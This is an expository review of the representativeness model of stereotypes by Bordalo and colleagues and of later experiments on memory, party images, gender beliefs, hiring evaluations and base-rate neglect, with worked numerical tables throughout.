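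The result depends on the comparison group. Scots have a similar share of redheads to the Irish, so R is close to 1 and there is little to exaggerate. In an appendix, Bordalo and colleagues suggest that people comparing the Irish with the Scots would be more likely to think of the Irish as Catholic, because the two groups differ most in religion. They call this context dependence, meaning that a belief about a group can change with the comparison group, even if the group itself stays the same.

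They also describe two versions in which only the order of the ratios matters. With truncation, people recall a fixed number of the most representative types and forget the rest. With rank-based discounting, each type loses a constant fraction of its weight for every place it falls in the ranking. The ages of Floridians, which Bordalo and colleagues take from the 2010 census, show how much the choice matters:

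| Age | Florida | United States | R | Believed if θ is 1 | Believed if weight halves with each rank | Believed if people recall two types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21% | 7% | 0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29% | 19% | 0% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27% | 32% | 61% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 23% | 42% | 39% |

People aged 65 and over are the smallest of the four age groups in Florida but the most representative. With θ at 1, however, their believed share rises only from 17% to 23%, which doesn't match the popular image of a state full of pensioners. Raising the believed share to half would take a θ of nearly 5, but at that value people would also believe that virtually all the Irish have red hair. The versions based on ranking produce a strong stereotype from a small difference, but they would do so even if Florida had only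 slightly more old people than the rest of the country.

Neither example tests the theory, because Bordalo and colleagues did not ask anyone how many Floridians are old or how many Irish people have red hair. A person could associate Florida with pensioners and still estimate their share of the population fairly accurately.

### When the most distinctive type is also the most common

A type's ratio for one group is the inverse of its ratio for the other, so the type most representative of the first group is least representative of the second. If both groups have the same most common type, that type can be the most representative of at most one of them, so at least one group's stereotype centres on a less common type. If the types that are common in one group are rare in the other, each group's stereotype centres on its own most common type. This is why the picture of Swedes as blond is fairly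 accurate.

Bordalo and colleagues illustrate the first case with a 2012 Gallup poll on human origins. The last two columns give the formula's results with θ = 1.

| View | Republicans | Democrats | Believed of Republicans | Believed of Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| God created humans in their present form | 58% | 41% | 72% | 22% |
| Humans evolved, guided by God | 31% | 32% | 26% | 25% |
| Humans evolved without God | 5% | 19% | 1% | 54% |

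Creation was the most common answer in both parties. It was also the most representative answer for Republicans, so the stereotype of them matches the majority view but exaggerates how many hold it. For Democrats, the most representative answer was evolution without God, which only about a fifth of them chose.

A 2014 version of the paper applies the same reasoning to poverty in the United States. In 2010, 27.4% of Black Americans were poor, compared with 9.9% of white Americans. Poverty is therefore diagnostic of Black Americans, although most people in both groups were not poor. With θ at 1, the believed poverty rate among Black Americans would be 56%. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that many negative stereotypes arise this way, because social groups are broadly similar and tend to differ in their less common types. They also note that poor white Americans outnumbered poor Black Americans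 by about two to one, since the white population was more than five times as large. A person who ignores the size of the groups could easily misjudge which one has more poor people, too.

### Averages, spreads and mathematics scores

Many traits come in degrees, such as income or test scores. Suppose that R rises steadily along the scale, so that each higher level is relatively more common in one group than in the other. Bordalo and colleagues prove that people will then overestimate the average of the higher group and underestimate that of the lower one. This is the kernel of truth in the model, since people are right about which group is higher but exaggerate the difference. If both groups have bell-shaped (normal) distributions with the same spread, the formula with θ reduces to:

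believed average = true average + θ × (true average − comparison group's average)

Both averages move away from each other, so with θ at 0.5 the believed gap is twice the real one.

In 2013, men averaged 531 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test, and women averaged 499. The distributions overlapped almost completely, but men were twice as likely as women to get a perfect score. If both distributions were bell-shaped with equal spreads, someone with a θ of 0.5 would believe that men averaged 547 and women 483.

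Bordalo and colleagues base their explanation mainly on the highest scores. These scores most distinguish men from women, so people think of high scorers when they think of men, and a difference among a few exceptional students becomes a belief about everyone. How well this explanation works again depends on the version of the model. In an invented example where 1% of men and 0.5% of women have perfect scores, a θ of 1 would raise the believed share among men only to about 2%. Most of the exaggeration would then come from small differences along the rest of the scale. The few perfect scorers could dominate people's image of men only if people forgot most of the other scores, as they do in the truncation version.

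Bordalo and colleagues support their model with a 2014 experiment by Ernesto Reuben, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, in which both men and women underestimated women's ability at simple mathematical tasks, even after allowing for past performance. The result fits the model, but it does not show that people were thinking of top scorers. SAT scores reflect effort and teaching as well as ability, and the model takes the difference in scores as given.

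When two groups have the same average but different spreads, the most representative members of the more varied group are at both ends of the scale, so people judge its average correctly but overestimate its spread. With a θ of 0.5, for example, standard deviations of 10 and 8 become 11.8 and 7.4. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that Americans may see immigrants as either unskilled or very highly skilled for this reason. Psychologists more often describe stereotypes as making the members of a group seem alike, and the exemplar model of Abbasi and colleagues always has that effect. In this case, the formula makes only the less varied group seem more uniform.

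### Why good news may not change a stereotype

R compares two groups, so a change that affects both may leave the stereotype in place. If 4% of one group and 2% of another commit crimes, and both rates halve, the believed rate may fall with the true one, but R is still 2 and crime still distinguishes the first group from the second. Bordalo and colleagues argue that a fall in crime improves a group's image more when the fall is concentrated in that group.

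Truncation leads to a stronger prediction, because people give no weight to a type they have forgotten and one more example of it does not change their belief. Someone who pictures a group as poor can meet a successful member, treat that person as an anomaly and go on thinking the same of the rest. This resembles Lippmann's exception that proves the rule, but does not require people to be protecting their self-respect. The stereotype may change abruptly once there is enough evidence to reverse the ranking of types, whereas with the smooth formula it would change gradually.

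### The medical test

Bordalo and colleagues also use the model to explain base-rate neglect. Suppose that 5% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the results would be:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Healthy | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

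Only 450 of the 925 people who test positive (49%) are sick. The model compares people who test positive with those who test negative. Sickness is about 88 times as common in the first group, so sick people are its most representative type. With θ at 0.5, people believe that someone who tests positive has a 93% chance of being sick. People also become too sure that someone who tests negative is healthy, but 99.4% of that group is healthy, so the error is too small to notice.

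Earlier economists had modelled base-rate neglect by giving the base rate less weight in Bayes' rule, as David Grether did in 1980. Under that approach, a reassuring test result can make a person more worried. If someone has a 95% chance of being healthy before a test but ignores this base rate completely, a negative result would lead them to put the chance at 95 in 105, or about 90%. In the newer model, beliefs always move in the right direction but too far. Bordalo and colleagues find their prediction more plausible but know of no experiment that tests it.

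A simpler explanation, as with the cab problem, is that people confuse P(t | G), here the chance of sickness given a positive test, with P(G | t). They would then answer 90%, which is so close to 93% that the medical test can hardly separate the two explanations. The example of red hair separates them better. If one person in 1,000 is Irish, and 1% of everyone else has red hair, then only about 1% of redheads are Irish. Someone who confused the two probabilities would think that 1% of the Irish had red hair, which is far too low, whereas the stereotype is too high. Bordalo and colleagues see the stereotype as a case of Kahneman's attribute substitution. They think that people understand the question, but that the hair colour that distinguishes the Irish comes to mind first and people then adjust their answer too little.

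The same arithmetic applies to the cab problem if the cabs that the witness would call Green are the group and those the witness would call Blue are the comparison group. With θ at 0.5, the believed chance that the cab was Green is 74%, not far from the usual answer of 80%. The causal version of the problem, in which one company's cabs have most of the accidents, contains the same frequencies, so the formula gives 74% again. But people's median answer to that version was 60%, and a theory based only on frequencies can't explain why the causal story changes people's answers.

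Bordalo and colleagues also acknowledge that their model of stereotypes does not cover the experiment with engineers and lawyers. Participants had to infer a man's group from his description, whereas the model describes how people predict a trait from a group.

### Shirts, shapes and ice cream

Real stereotypes have a history, and researchers cannot change the comparison group to test its effect. Bordalo and colleagues therefore used groups of cartoon figures that participants could not already have opinions about. They showed 301 people a picture of 25 girls and 25 boys in coloured T-shirts for 15 seconds, gave them a short unrelated task, then asked about the colours and paid a bonus for correct answers.

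| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Control condition | 13 purple, 12 green | 13 purple, 12 green |
| Test condition | 13 purple, 12 green | 13 purple, 12 blue |

The girls are the same in both conditions, but in the second only girls wear green. The theory predicts that people will then overestimate how many girls wear green and how many boys wear blue. The researchers varied which colour was assigned to each role, so that no colour would stand out more than the others.

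Participants named the less common colour in a group as the more common one in 35% of answers in the control condition and 46% in the test condition. In both conditions, the correct answer was one more shirt of the more common colour than of the less common one. Participants' average estimate was 0.54 more in the control condition and 0.72 fewer in the test condition.

This is good evidence that a comparison group can change what people remember about a group. The test condition also had half as many green shirts in the whole picture, which should have made green seem less common. But the experiment doesn't test the size of the effect the formula predicts. None of the boys wore green, so R is infinite, and the formula predicts that any θ above 0 would lead people to believe that all the girls wore green. The observed shift was a little over one shirt.

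The T-shirt experiment was the last of several attempts. Bordalo and colleagues had first used coloured shapes and then vehicles, changing the design each time to remove problems. With red and blue shapes in envelopes, the results from 66 people at a Stanford laboratory went in the wrong direction, though not significantly. With vehicles, the mistake rose from 22% to 40% of answers among 57 people online. Across all six samples of this kind, with 741 people, participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to think a type was the most common when it was representative, and the effect went in the predicted direction in five of the six. The appendix reports all the attempts, including the failures, but a design that researchers have repeatedly improved will tend to give a more favourable result than an average attempt.

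They had less success with traits that come in degrees. In one experiment, participants saw 24 chocolate and 24 strawberry ice cream cones with one to five scoops each. The strawberry cones had slightly more scoops on average, but in the test condition only chocolate cones had five. If people remember a group by its distinctive extreme, they should wrongly think that the chocolate cones had more scoops on average. This is a harder test than the one with T-shirts, because a few tall cones have to make people misjudge which flavor has the higher average.

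| Participants | Chose chocolate, control condition | Chose chocolate, test condition |
|---|---|---|
| 65 people online | 34% | 67% |
| 56 people in a laboratory | 45% | 36% |
| 101 people in a laboratory, with an extra task to disguise the purpose | 51% | 56% |

The online participants chose chocolate much more often in the test condition, but even they did not give significantly higher estimates of the average number of scoops on the chocolate cones. An earlier design with rectangles of different heights also worked online and failed in the laboratory. Over all five samples, the mistake became 9.3 percentage points more common, just short of statistical significance. It rose by 25 points online and fell slightly in the laboratory. Bordalo and colleagues suspect that students in the laboratory feared a trick question, but had no direct evidence of this. The SAT example relies on the idea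 that a small difference at the extreme can distort the picture of a whole group. That idea therefore has weaker support than the idea that comparison matters.

### What people think liberals and conservatives believe

For evidence about real groups, Bordalo and colleagues used two sets of American survey data. In the first, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered 45 questions about morality on a six-point scale. Some gave their own view, while others guessed the view of a "typical liberal" or a "typical conservative". The second set came from a national election survey with more than 20,000 respondents between 1964 and 2012. It covered ten issues, each in several years, on a seven-point scale. This gave 111 cases for comparing the believed difference between the two sides with the real one.

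People exaggerated the difference in 109 of the 111 cases, by an average of 0.62 points on the scale. Their guesses were further off when the most representative answers were uncommon. For example, when rating how much it mattered morally whether someone had cared for a weak or vulnerable person, conservatives averaged 4.21, but people guessed 3.15. Low ratings were the most representative of conservatives but not the most common. On whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, conservatives' most representative answer was also their most common, and people's guess was only 0.09 points off.

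People's beliefs about each side also depended on the other side's views. Among issues on which conservatives held the same average position, people thought them 0.58 points more conservative for every point by which liberals were more liberal. The corresponding figure for beliefs about liberals was 0.25. People who knew a group's true position would have no reason to take the other group's into account. The direction of both effects fits the theory, but their sizes don't fit its simple version. If people add 0.58 of the gap between the groups to conservatives' true position, their belief should move by 1.58 points for every point that conservatives move, but it moved by 0.96.

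Bordalo and colleagues also calculated what people would believe if they forgot some of the positions on the scale. They compared forgetting the least representative positions with forgetting the least common ones, and both with remembering everything. These are the average squared errors of the best prediction of each kind, where a lower number is better:

| Beliefs about | Forgetting the least representative | Forgetting the least common | Forgetting nothing |
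|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, moral questions | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Liberals, moral questions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Conservatives, election survey | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Liberals, election survey | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Representativeness predicts best in three of the four rows, though only slightly in the second. In those three rows, the best prediction came from assuming that people forget only the one or two least representative positions. People evidently kept most of the range in mind and forgot the end that least fitted the group, rather than picturing every liberal as an extreme liberal.

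The surveys' measures of belief have two problems. The election survey asked where the Democratic and Republican parties stood, and Bordalo and colleagues compared the answers with the average views of people who called themselves liberal or conservative. A party can hold a more extreme position than those people, so some of the apparent exaggeration may be accurate. The moral questions avoid this problem but use the word "typical", which was already ambiguous in Katz and Braly's checklist. Respondents may have described the most recognisable sort of liberal while knowing that the average liberal was more moderate. Bordalo and colleagues reply that the answers are close to an average shifted towards the representative positions, and far from the most common position. This rules out the reading of "typical" as "most common", but describing a recognisable liberal would shift the answers in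 the same way.

Hostility towards the other side does not easily explain the pattern. On the moral questions, conservatives exaggerated their own side's position by 0.35 points and the liberal position by only 0.03. In the election survey, liberals exaggerated their own side's position more than the other side's. The model does not include who is judging, so it can't explain these differences either.

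### What the model takes as given

Calculating R requires knowing which types people have in mind and which comparison group they are using. A survey question usually specifies both, but everyday situations often don't, and Bordalo and colleagues say they have no theory of how people choose. Their example is college athletes, who may seem like poor students compared with other students, and not very strong compared with professional athletes. An observer who already knows the stereotype can almost always find a comparison group that would produce it. The theory is therefore easiest to refute when researchers fix the comparison in advance, as they did with the T-shirts.

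The types raise a similar difficulty. Asked to guess the job of a Democratic voter, people may think of a professor, though a professor of comparative literature is probably even more representative. Bordalo and colleagues deal with this by adding a constant, k, to the bottom of the ratio:

ease of recall = P(t | G) ÷ (P(t | comparison group) + k)

When k is 0, only representativeness matters, and when k is very large, people recall whatever is most common. With a moderate k, people tend to recall types that are both distinctive and reasonably common. A moderate k also keeps the ratio finite when nobody in the comparison group has the trait, as with the green shirts. But k is another number researchers can adjust to fit the results.

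Representativeness is not the only influence on what people recall. The 2014 version suggests that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, an American asked about Arabs might have thought of terrorists sooner than Bedouins, even though Bedouins are vastly more numerous and also more representative, since all Bedouins are Arabs. News coverage made terrorists easier to recall, which is an example of the availability heuristic.

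The model also does not easily explain why people underestimate real differences. When two groups differ steadily along a scale, any θ above 0 makes the believed gap larger than the real one. That fits the political surveys, but in the studies of racial, ethnic and gender stereotypes that Jussim and colleagues reviewed, people's errors more often made the gap too small than too large. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on exaggeration varies by topic and that representativeness is only one influence on belief, but their model does not predict when another influence will outweigh it.

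Finally, if two groups are identical, every R is 1 and the formula produces no stereotype. But Hamilton and Gifford's participants saw a difference between two groups that behaved equally well, and people in Toma City came to distrust groups that were as helpful as the rest. The model can explain such cases only if people start from false figures, which it then exaggerates. Suppose that 40% of librarians and 40% of booksellers are shy, but a visitor meets three shy librarians out of five and one shy bookseller out of five. If the visitor takes 60% and 20% as the shares for the whole groups, a θ of 0.5 turns them into 79% and 9%, and the stereotype's kernel of truth is a difference found only among the ten people the visitor met.

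## Testing the model on memory, party images, gender and hiring: 2018 to 2025

The 2016 model assumes that a group's distinctive traits come to mind more easily than its common ones, but the evidence for the model did not show why. Later researchers looked for the cause in memory. They also studied whether comparisons between groups distort what people think of political parties, men's and women's abilities, and individual job applicants.

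### Memories that get in each other's way

Learning to pair a word first with one partner and then with another makes both pairs harder to remember, an effect psychologists call interference. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2019), in *Memory and Representativeness*, propose that it also happens between groups. When someone tries to think of brown-haired Irish people, their many memories of brown-haired people from elsewhere interfere. Red-haired Irish people are easier to recall because there are fewer memories of red-haired people from elsewhere. A trait is therefore easier to recall the more common it is in the group and the rarer it is outside it, which is roughly what the ratio R in the 2016 formula measures.

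To test this, they showed 1,013 people 50 images for about a second each. Half were numbers, 10 orange and 15 blue. The other half were grey shapes for some participants and blue words for others. Participants then said which colour a randomly chosen number was likely to be, and how many numbers of each colour they had seen.

| | With grey shapes | With blue words |
|---|---|---|
| Said the number was probably orange | 35% | 56% |
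| Recalled more orange numbers than blue ones | 30% | 44% |
| Median share of numbers recalled as orange (true share 40%) | 44% | 50% |

Everyone saw the same numbers, so only the other images can explain the difference. A vague impression of the colours can't explain it, because when the words were blue, 40 of the 50 images were blue, which should have made people more inclined to answer "blue". People also didn't confuse the share of numbers that were orange with the share of orange images that were numbers. The second share was 100%, so if they had mixed the two up, hardly anyone would have answered 50%. The effect was about the same among 790 other people who judged faces or solved puzzles before answering, so it does not depend on the images still being fresh in mind.

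More than a third of participants gave the wrong answer even with grey shapes, where the theory predicts little distortion. Bordalo and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the difficulty of the task.

They then replaced some of the blue words with orange ones, which should make orange numbers harder to recall and blue ones easier. These are the results from the online participants:

| Orange words among the 25 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
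|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said the number was probably orange | 54% | 49% | 47% | 47% | 46% | 31% |

The formula predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but not its shape. With θ at 0.5, it predicts that people will believe 73% of the numbers are orange when there is one orange word and 40% when there are ten, but their answers hardly differed. As with the T-shirts, the comparison group matters, but the exact ratio does not predict by how much.

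In one experiment, all 647 participants saw the same 10 large orange numbers, 15 small blue numbers and 25 large blue words, and only the question varied. Of those asked about colour, 40% said that a random number was probably orange. Of those asked about size, only 17% said that it was probably large, although the orange numbers and the large numbers were the same ten. On Bordalo and colleagues' account, a question about colour makes the blue words compete with the blue numbers in memory, while a question about size makes the large words compete with the large numbers. Because everyone had seen the same images in the same way, the difference must have arisen when they answered rather than when they looked.

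People know many real groups mainly through the media, and hearing about a trait repeatedly also makes it easier to recall. Bordalo and colleagues accept this but point out that repetition doesn't explain why the media and other people focus on those traits.

### What people think the parties look like

In 2015, Ahler and Sood asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of each main party's supporters belonged to four groups commonly associated with that party (*The Parties in our Heads*, 2017; published in a journal in 2018). The average estimate was too high for all eight groups, by an average of 342%. More than half of that figure comes from one group, high earners, who made up 2.2% of Republicans, while the average estimate was 38.2%.

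The pattern fits the idea that people exaggerate diagnostic traits, but it also fits a rival explanation that has nothing to do with parties. David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis argued in 2017 that people who are unsure of a proportion move their estimate towards a middling value, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. YouGov found both errors in a survey of Americans. On average, for example, respondents estimated that 58% of adults are Christian, when the true figure was 70%, and that 65% have at least a high school degree, when it was 89%. Estimates were most accurate for groups close to half the population, such as married people.

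A simple version of this explanation, with one half as the middling value, raises the true odds to a power below 1:

believed odds = (true odds)^γ

If γ (gamma) is one third, 70% becomes 57% and 89% becomes 67%, close to YouGov's results. The last column of the table below applies the same rule to the parties.

| Group | True share | Average estimate | Estimate by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are Black | 24% | 42% | 40% |
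| Democrats in a union | 11% | 39% | 33% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6% | 32% | 29% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 9% | 29% | 31% |
| Republicans earning over $250,000 | 2% | 38% | 22% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34% | 42% | 45% |
| Republicans from the South | 36% | 40% | 45% |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 21% | 39% | 39% |

The rule uses no information about which groups people associate with which party, yet it comes within seven points of the average estimate for every group except high earners. Representativeness does not easily explain the estimate for high earners either. If 1% of Democrats earned that much, the 2016 formula with a θ of 1 would raise the believed share among Republicans only to about 5%.

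Weisberg, in *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, reports that Landy and colleagues' data gave no reason for a special explanation for particular social groups, and warns against treating such errors as signs of prejudice. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, argue similarly about Americans' estimates of ethnic and religious minorities, among others. That year YouGov surveyed another 3,906 Americans and again found that they greatly overestimated the size of small groups.

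The two explanations make opposite predictions about some groups that Ahler and Sood's main survey left out. Union members are a small group that people associate with Democrats. Representativeness would therefore lead people to underestimate the share of Republicans who belong to a union, while a shift towards the middle would lead them to overestimate it. The predictions also differ for a trait that most supporters of one party have and that is less common in the other. People would overestimate the size of that majority under representativeness and underestimate it under a shift towards the middle.

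Some existing data do favour an explanation specific to parties. For seven of the eight groups, the people who followed politics most closely gave the most exaggerated estimates, although they should have been more certain than others. People were also further off about the opposing party than about their own. Democrats thought that 44% of Republicans earned over $250,000, while Republicans thought 33% did. Ahler and Sood also report experimental evidence that the errors do not come from a general difficulty with numbers or from ignorance of how common each group is in the population. People who were told the true shares for the opposing party rated its supporters as less extreme and felt less distant from them.

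The experiment with coloured numbers distinguishes the explanations more clearly, because the true share of orange numbers was always 40%. A shift towards the middle can explain why people recalled 44% with grey shapes, but not why they recalled 50% with blue words. People may well recall too many distinctive examples and then hedge because they are unsure. Hedging could also help explain why people often underestimate real differences between groups, which is a problem for the 2016 model. With γ at one third, people would estimate shares of 40% and 60% as 47% and 53%.

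In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied the 2016 formula for averages to six language models, all since superseded. They asked the models where each party stood on ten issues from the American national election survey and compared the answers with the views of the party's supporters. The number corresponding to θ averaged 0.44 for human respondents and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models, so all six exaggerated more than people did, though the results varied widely by issue. As in the 2016 analysis, comparing parties with their supporters may overstate the exaggeration.

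### Ability in different subjects

Bordalo and colleagues also applied their 2016 model to gender in *Beliefs about Gender* (2019), which examines what men and women believe about their own and other people's ability in different subjects. They argue that people's tendency to exaggerate real differences helps explain both the direction and the size of the errors in these beliefs.

Suppose women average 60 and men 50 on a test in one subject, and the averages are reversed in another. With θ at 0.5, people would believe that women average 65 in the first subject and 45 in the second. A general prejudice against women, or a general lack of confidence among them, would instead lower beliefs about women in both. The model therefore predicts that the same woman could overrate herself in one subject and underrate herself in the other.

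Researchers can't change how well men and women do in a real subject, though, and people have heard about such differences since childhood. To test whether the comparison itself causes the error, researchers have to set the size of the gap themselves, as they did in the next two experiments.

### Misreading the evidence about a person

In Phelps's model of statistical discrimination, an employer weighs an applicant's score against the group average. If the employer has a false belief about the group, they get that average wrong. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023), in *Seeing What Is Representative*, suggest that comparing groups can also distort how the employer reads the score. For example, an employer who knows that graduates of an elite college tend to be more skilled may look for signs of skill in their CVs and signs of weakness in other applicants' CVs. The employer could know each college's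 average exactly and still judge equally good CVs differently. Esponda and colleagues call this representative signal distortion. In their model, it is larger when the group averages are further apart and when the evidence is less clear.

In the test, 241 Americans estimated the scores of imaginary people over 75 rounds. Scores averaged 40 in the green group and 60 in the orange group. Participants first studied the distributions of both groups and passed a quiz on them, and the distributions stayed on the screen. In each round, a grid of 100 dots appeared for a quarter of a second, which was too short to count the black ones. The number of black dots equaled the person's score. After each guess, participants saw the true score.

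| Condition | Average error, green group | Average error, orange group |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the group before seeing the dots | −1.7 | +1.8 |
| Learned the group after seeing the dots | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Never learned the group | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Knew of only one group throughout | +0.4 | −0.2 |

These figures are from the second half of the rounds. Only the errors in the first row are statistically distinguishable from zero, and they persisted after dozens of rounds of feedback.

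A false belief about the groups is an unlikely cause. Participants gave the group average a weight of only about 0.18, so an error of 1.8 points would require misjudging that average by about 10 points while it was in front of them. A false belief should also have affected people who learned the group after seeing the dots, since they still used the group average in their answer, but their error was smaller. Across all 75 rounds it did not disappear, so distorted memory or beliefs may have played a small part early on.

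The last row is evidence against ordinary confirmation bias, in which people see what they already expect. People who judged only orange scores also expected about 60 dots, but they did not overestimate. The distortion appeared only when people had another group to compare with.

The participants also neglected base rates. Given how poorly they could judge the dots, they should have given the group average a weight of about 0.44, more than twice what they gave it. This error made them treat the groups more alike, while misreading the dots had the opposite effect. For a person with a true score of 50, the average guess was about 53 if the person was orange and 46 if green. About half of this 7-point gap came from using the group averages and half from misreading the dots. Someone who made neither mistake would have discriminated about as much, with a gap of about 9 points, but would have guessed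 more accurately.

Esponda and colleagues calculate that removing only the distortion would halve the gap without reducing accuracy. Also correcting base-rate neglect would improve accuracy by about a quarter but more than double the remaining gap.

What an employer could do about biased evaluations depends on whether they come from misreading evidence or from false beliefs about groups. In an earlier draft, *Contrast-Biased Evaluation* (2022), Esponda and colleagues cite evidence that giving people correct statistics can reduce discrimination based on false beliefs. But their own participants already had correct statistics, so a better remedy was to have them read the evidence before learning the person's group. Having each evaluator judge only one group also worked, but it may not work outside the laboratory, where an evaluator who sees only women's CVs could still compare them with men.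 They also mention a 2016 study in which people relied more on group stereotypes when they judged candidates separately than when they judged them side by side.

### Choosing how much to find out

Dots shown for a quarter of a second are easy to misjudge, and employers usually have longer to read a CV. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, gave evaluators clearer evidence and, in some cases, let them decide how much of it to see. They gave 200 people a short test in mathematics and science, and counted those in the top half as "above the bar". From these candidates they built four pools, each with 25 men and 25 women. In one pool 60% of each sex were above the bar, and in another 40% of each were. In the other two, 60% of one sex and 40% of the other were above the bar.

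The 3,200 evaluators learned the exact percentages for their pool. Each judged five candidates, first seeing the candidate's sex and a few irrelevant preferences, such as lions over tigers. They could then see up to five signs, each a plus or a minus. Each sign had a 75% chance of being a plus if the candidate was above the bar and a 25% chance otherwise. Half of the evaluators had to see all five signs. The others paid 5 cents a sign, could stop at any point, and could earn a $7 bonus for a correct decision.

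Evaluators did not favour men or women overall, but the other sex's results affected their estimates. If 60% of women are above the bar, a woman drawn at random has a 60% chance of being above it, whatever the figure for men. Yet evaluators' first estimates for candidates from a 60% group were about 3 points higher when the other group was at 40%. Their first estimates for candidates from a 40% group were about 2 points lower when the other group was at 60%. This is a distorted belief about the group, as in the 2016 model, but the distortion is slight, perhaps because the evaluators had the true percentages at hand. Raising 60% to 63% takes a θ of only about 0.15.

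The difference grew when evaluators could decide how much to find out:

| Share above the bar in the candidate's group | Share in the other group | Candidates judged above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 60% | 61% |
| 40% | 40% | 46% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |

Among evaluators who had to see all five signs, the comparison had no significant effect on the final decision.

One reason for the difference is that evaluators were less likely to seek evidence about the people for whom it was most needed. In a quarter of cases, they decided without seeing any signs. In those cases, the comparison with the other group had changed their first estimate by nearly 6 points, versus about 3 points in the rest. Evaluators were also more likely to stop after a sign that agreed with the group's record, such as a plus for someone from a 60% group, and this tendency was stronger when the two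 groups differed.

The comparison also affected how people used the evidence. By Bayes' rule, one plus should raise a candidate from a 40% group to 67%, and one minus should lower a candidate from a 60% group to 33%. Among those who had to see every sign, a first plus raised the estimate for a candidate from a 40% group by about 2 points less when the other group was stronger. A first minus lowered the estimate for a candidate from a 60% group by about 2 points less when the other group was weaker. These differences add to those in the first estimates. When the sign agreed with the group's record, the comparison made no significant difference.

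This resembles the distortion that Esponda and colleagues found, but it can't have quite the same cause. Evaluators could not have mistaken a plus for a minus, and they knew how reliable the signs were, so they must have weighted the same sign differently rather than seen it differently.

The evaluators who could choose got 25% of their decisions wrong, compared with 16% for those who had to see everything. Coffman and colleagues calculate that someone using Bayes' rule to earn as much as possible would always have bought at least three signs, but the median was two. Stopping early did not save time, because evaluators had to do a dull task for each sign they skipped, and on average they took about three minutes longer than the others. They may have saved some thought, which the experiment could not measure.

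## Why base rates are used in one wording and ignored in another: 1995 to 2026

The people who judged dots in Esponda and colleagues' experiment gave the group average less than half the weight it deserved. This looks like the base-rate neglect that Kahneman and Tversky found in 1973. But people neglect base rates much more in some wordings of a problem than in others, so the neglect isn't a fixed tendency.

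### Percentages and counts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that people seem bad at using base rates largely because psychologists give them percentages. Their main example is a forty-year-old woman who has a positive mammogram in routine screening. The same facts can come in either form:

| | Percentages | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Women who have breast cancer | 1% | 10 of every 1,000 |
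| Positive results among women with cancer | 80% | 8 of every 10 |
| Positive results among women without cancer | 9.6% | 95 of every 990 |
| Chance of cancer after a positive result | (0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) | 8 ÷ (8 + 95) |

Both calculations give 7.8%. In a 1982 report that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite, 95 of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%.

Solving the count version takes only one addition and one division, in whole numbers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old doctor in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 patients. To judge a new patient with a certain symptom, she only has to remember how many people with that symptom had the disease and how many did not. Later researchers call such counts natural frequencies. The base rate of 10 in 1,000 doesn't appear in the calculation, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare the disease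 is. Someone can therefore answer the count version correctly without thinking about the base rate.

Describing a group instead of one person does not by itself make the problem easier. "1% of women have breast cancer" requires the same awkward calculation as "the probability is 1%". When 15 students in Konstanz solved problems in both forms, they used a correct method in 60 of 540 answers when the problem gave percentages of a group, and in 66 of 540 when it gave probabilities for one person.

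In the main experiment, 60 students in Salzburg worked on 15 problems, including the cab problem. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accepted an answer only if it was exactly right and the student's written working showed a correct method. 16% of answers met this standard when the problems gave percentages, and 46% did when they gave counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) later reported that physicians also gave the right answer 46% of the time with counts.

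The usual success rate is lower than in Salzburg, where the students may have done better because they had plenty of time and had to write down their reasoning. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) pooled 90 results from 30 papers and confirmed that counts help, though the gain was smaller when both versions included a picture or had already combined some of the figures. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that the published meta-analysis found that 24% of people solved the problems with counts and 4% with percentages.

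Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, compare two explanations of why counts help. One is that people evolved to process counts automatically. The other is that counts make it easier to see one set as part of another, here the 8 women as part of the 103, although people still have to think it through. An automatic skill should not depend much on numerical ability, but when Chapman and Liu (2009) tested 342 college students in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, the counts mainly helped those with high numerical ability. Counts may also help more with the arithmetic than with awareness of base rates. *Measures of Bayesian Reasoning Performance on 'Normal' and 'Natural' Frequency Tasks* (2016) reports no link between the format and avoiding errors such as base-rate neglect.

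### How much weight people give base rates

People rarely ignore base rates altogether, even when the rates are given as percentages. Jonathan Koehler argued in a 1996 review that people usually use them to some degree. The base rate had a small effect even in the experiment with engineers and lawyers.

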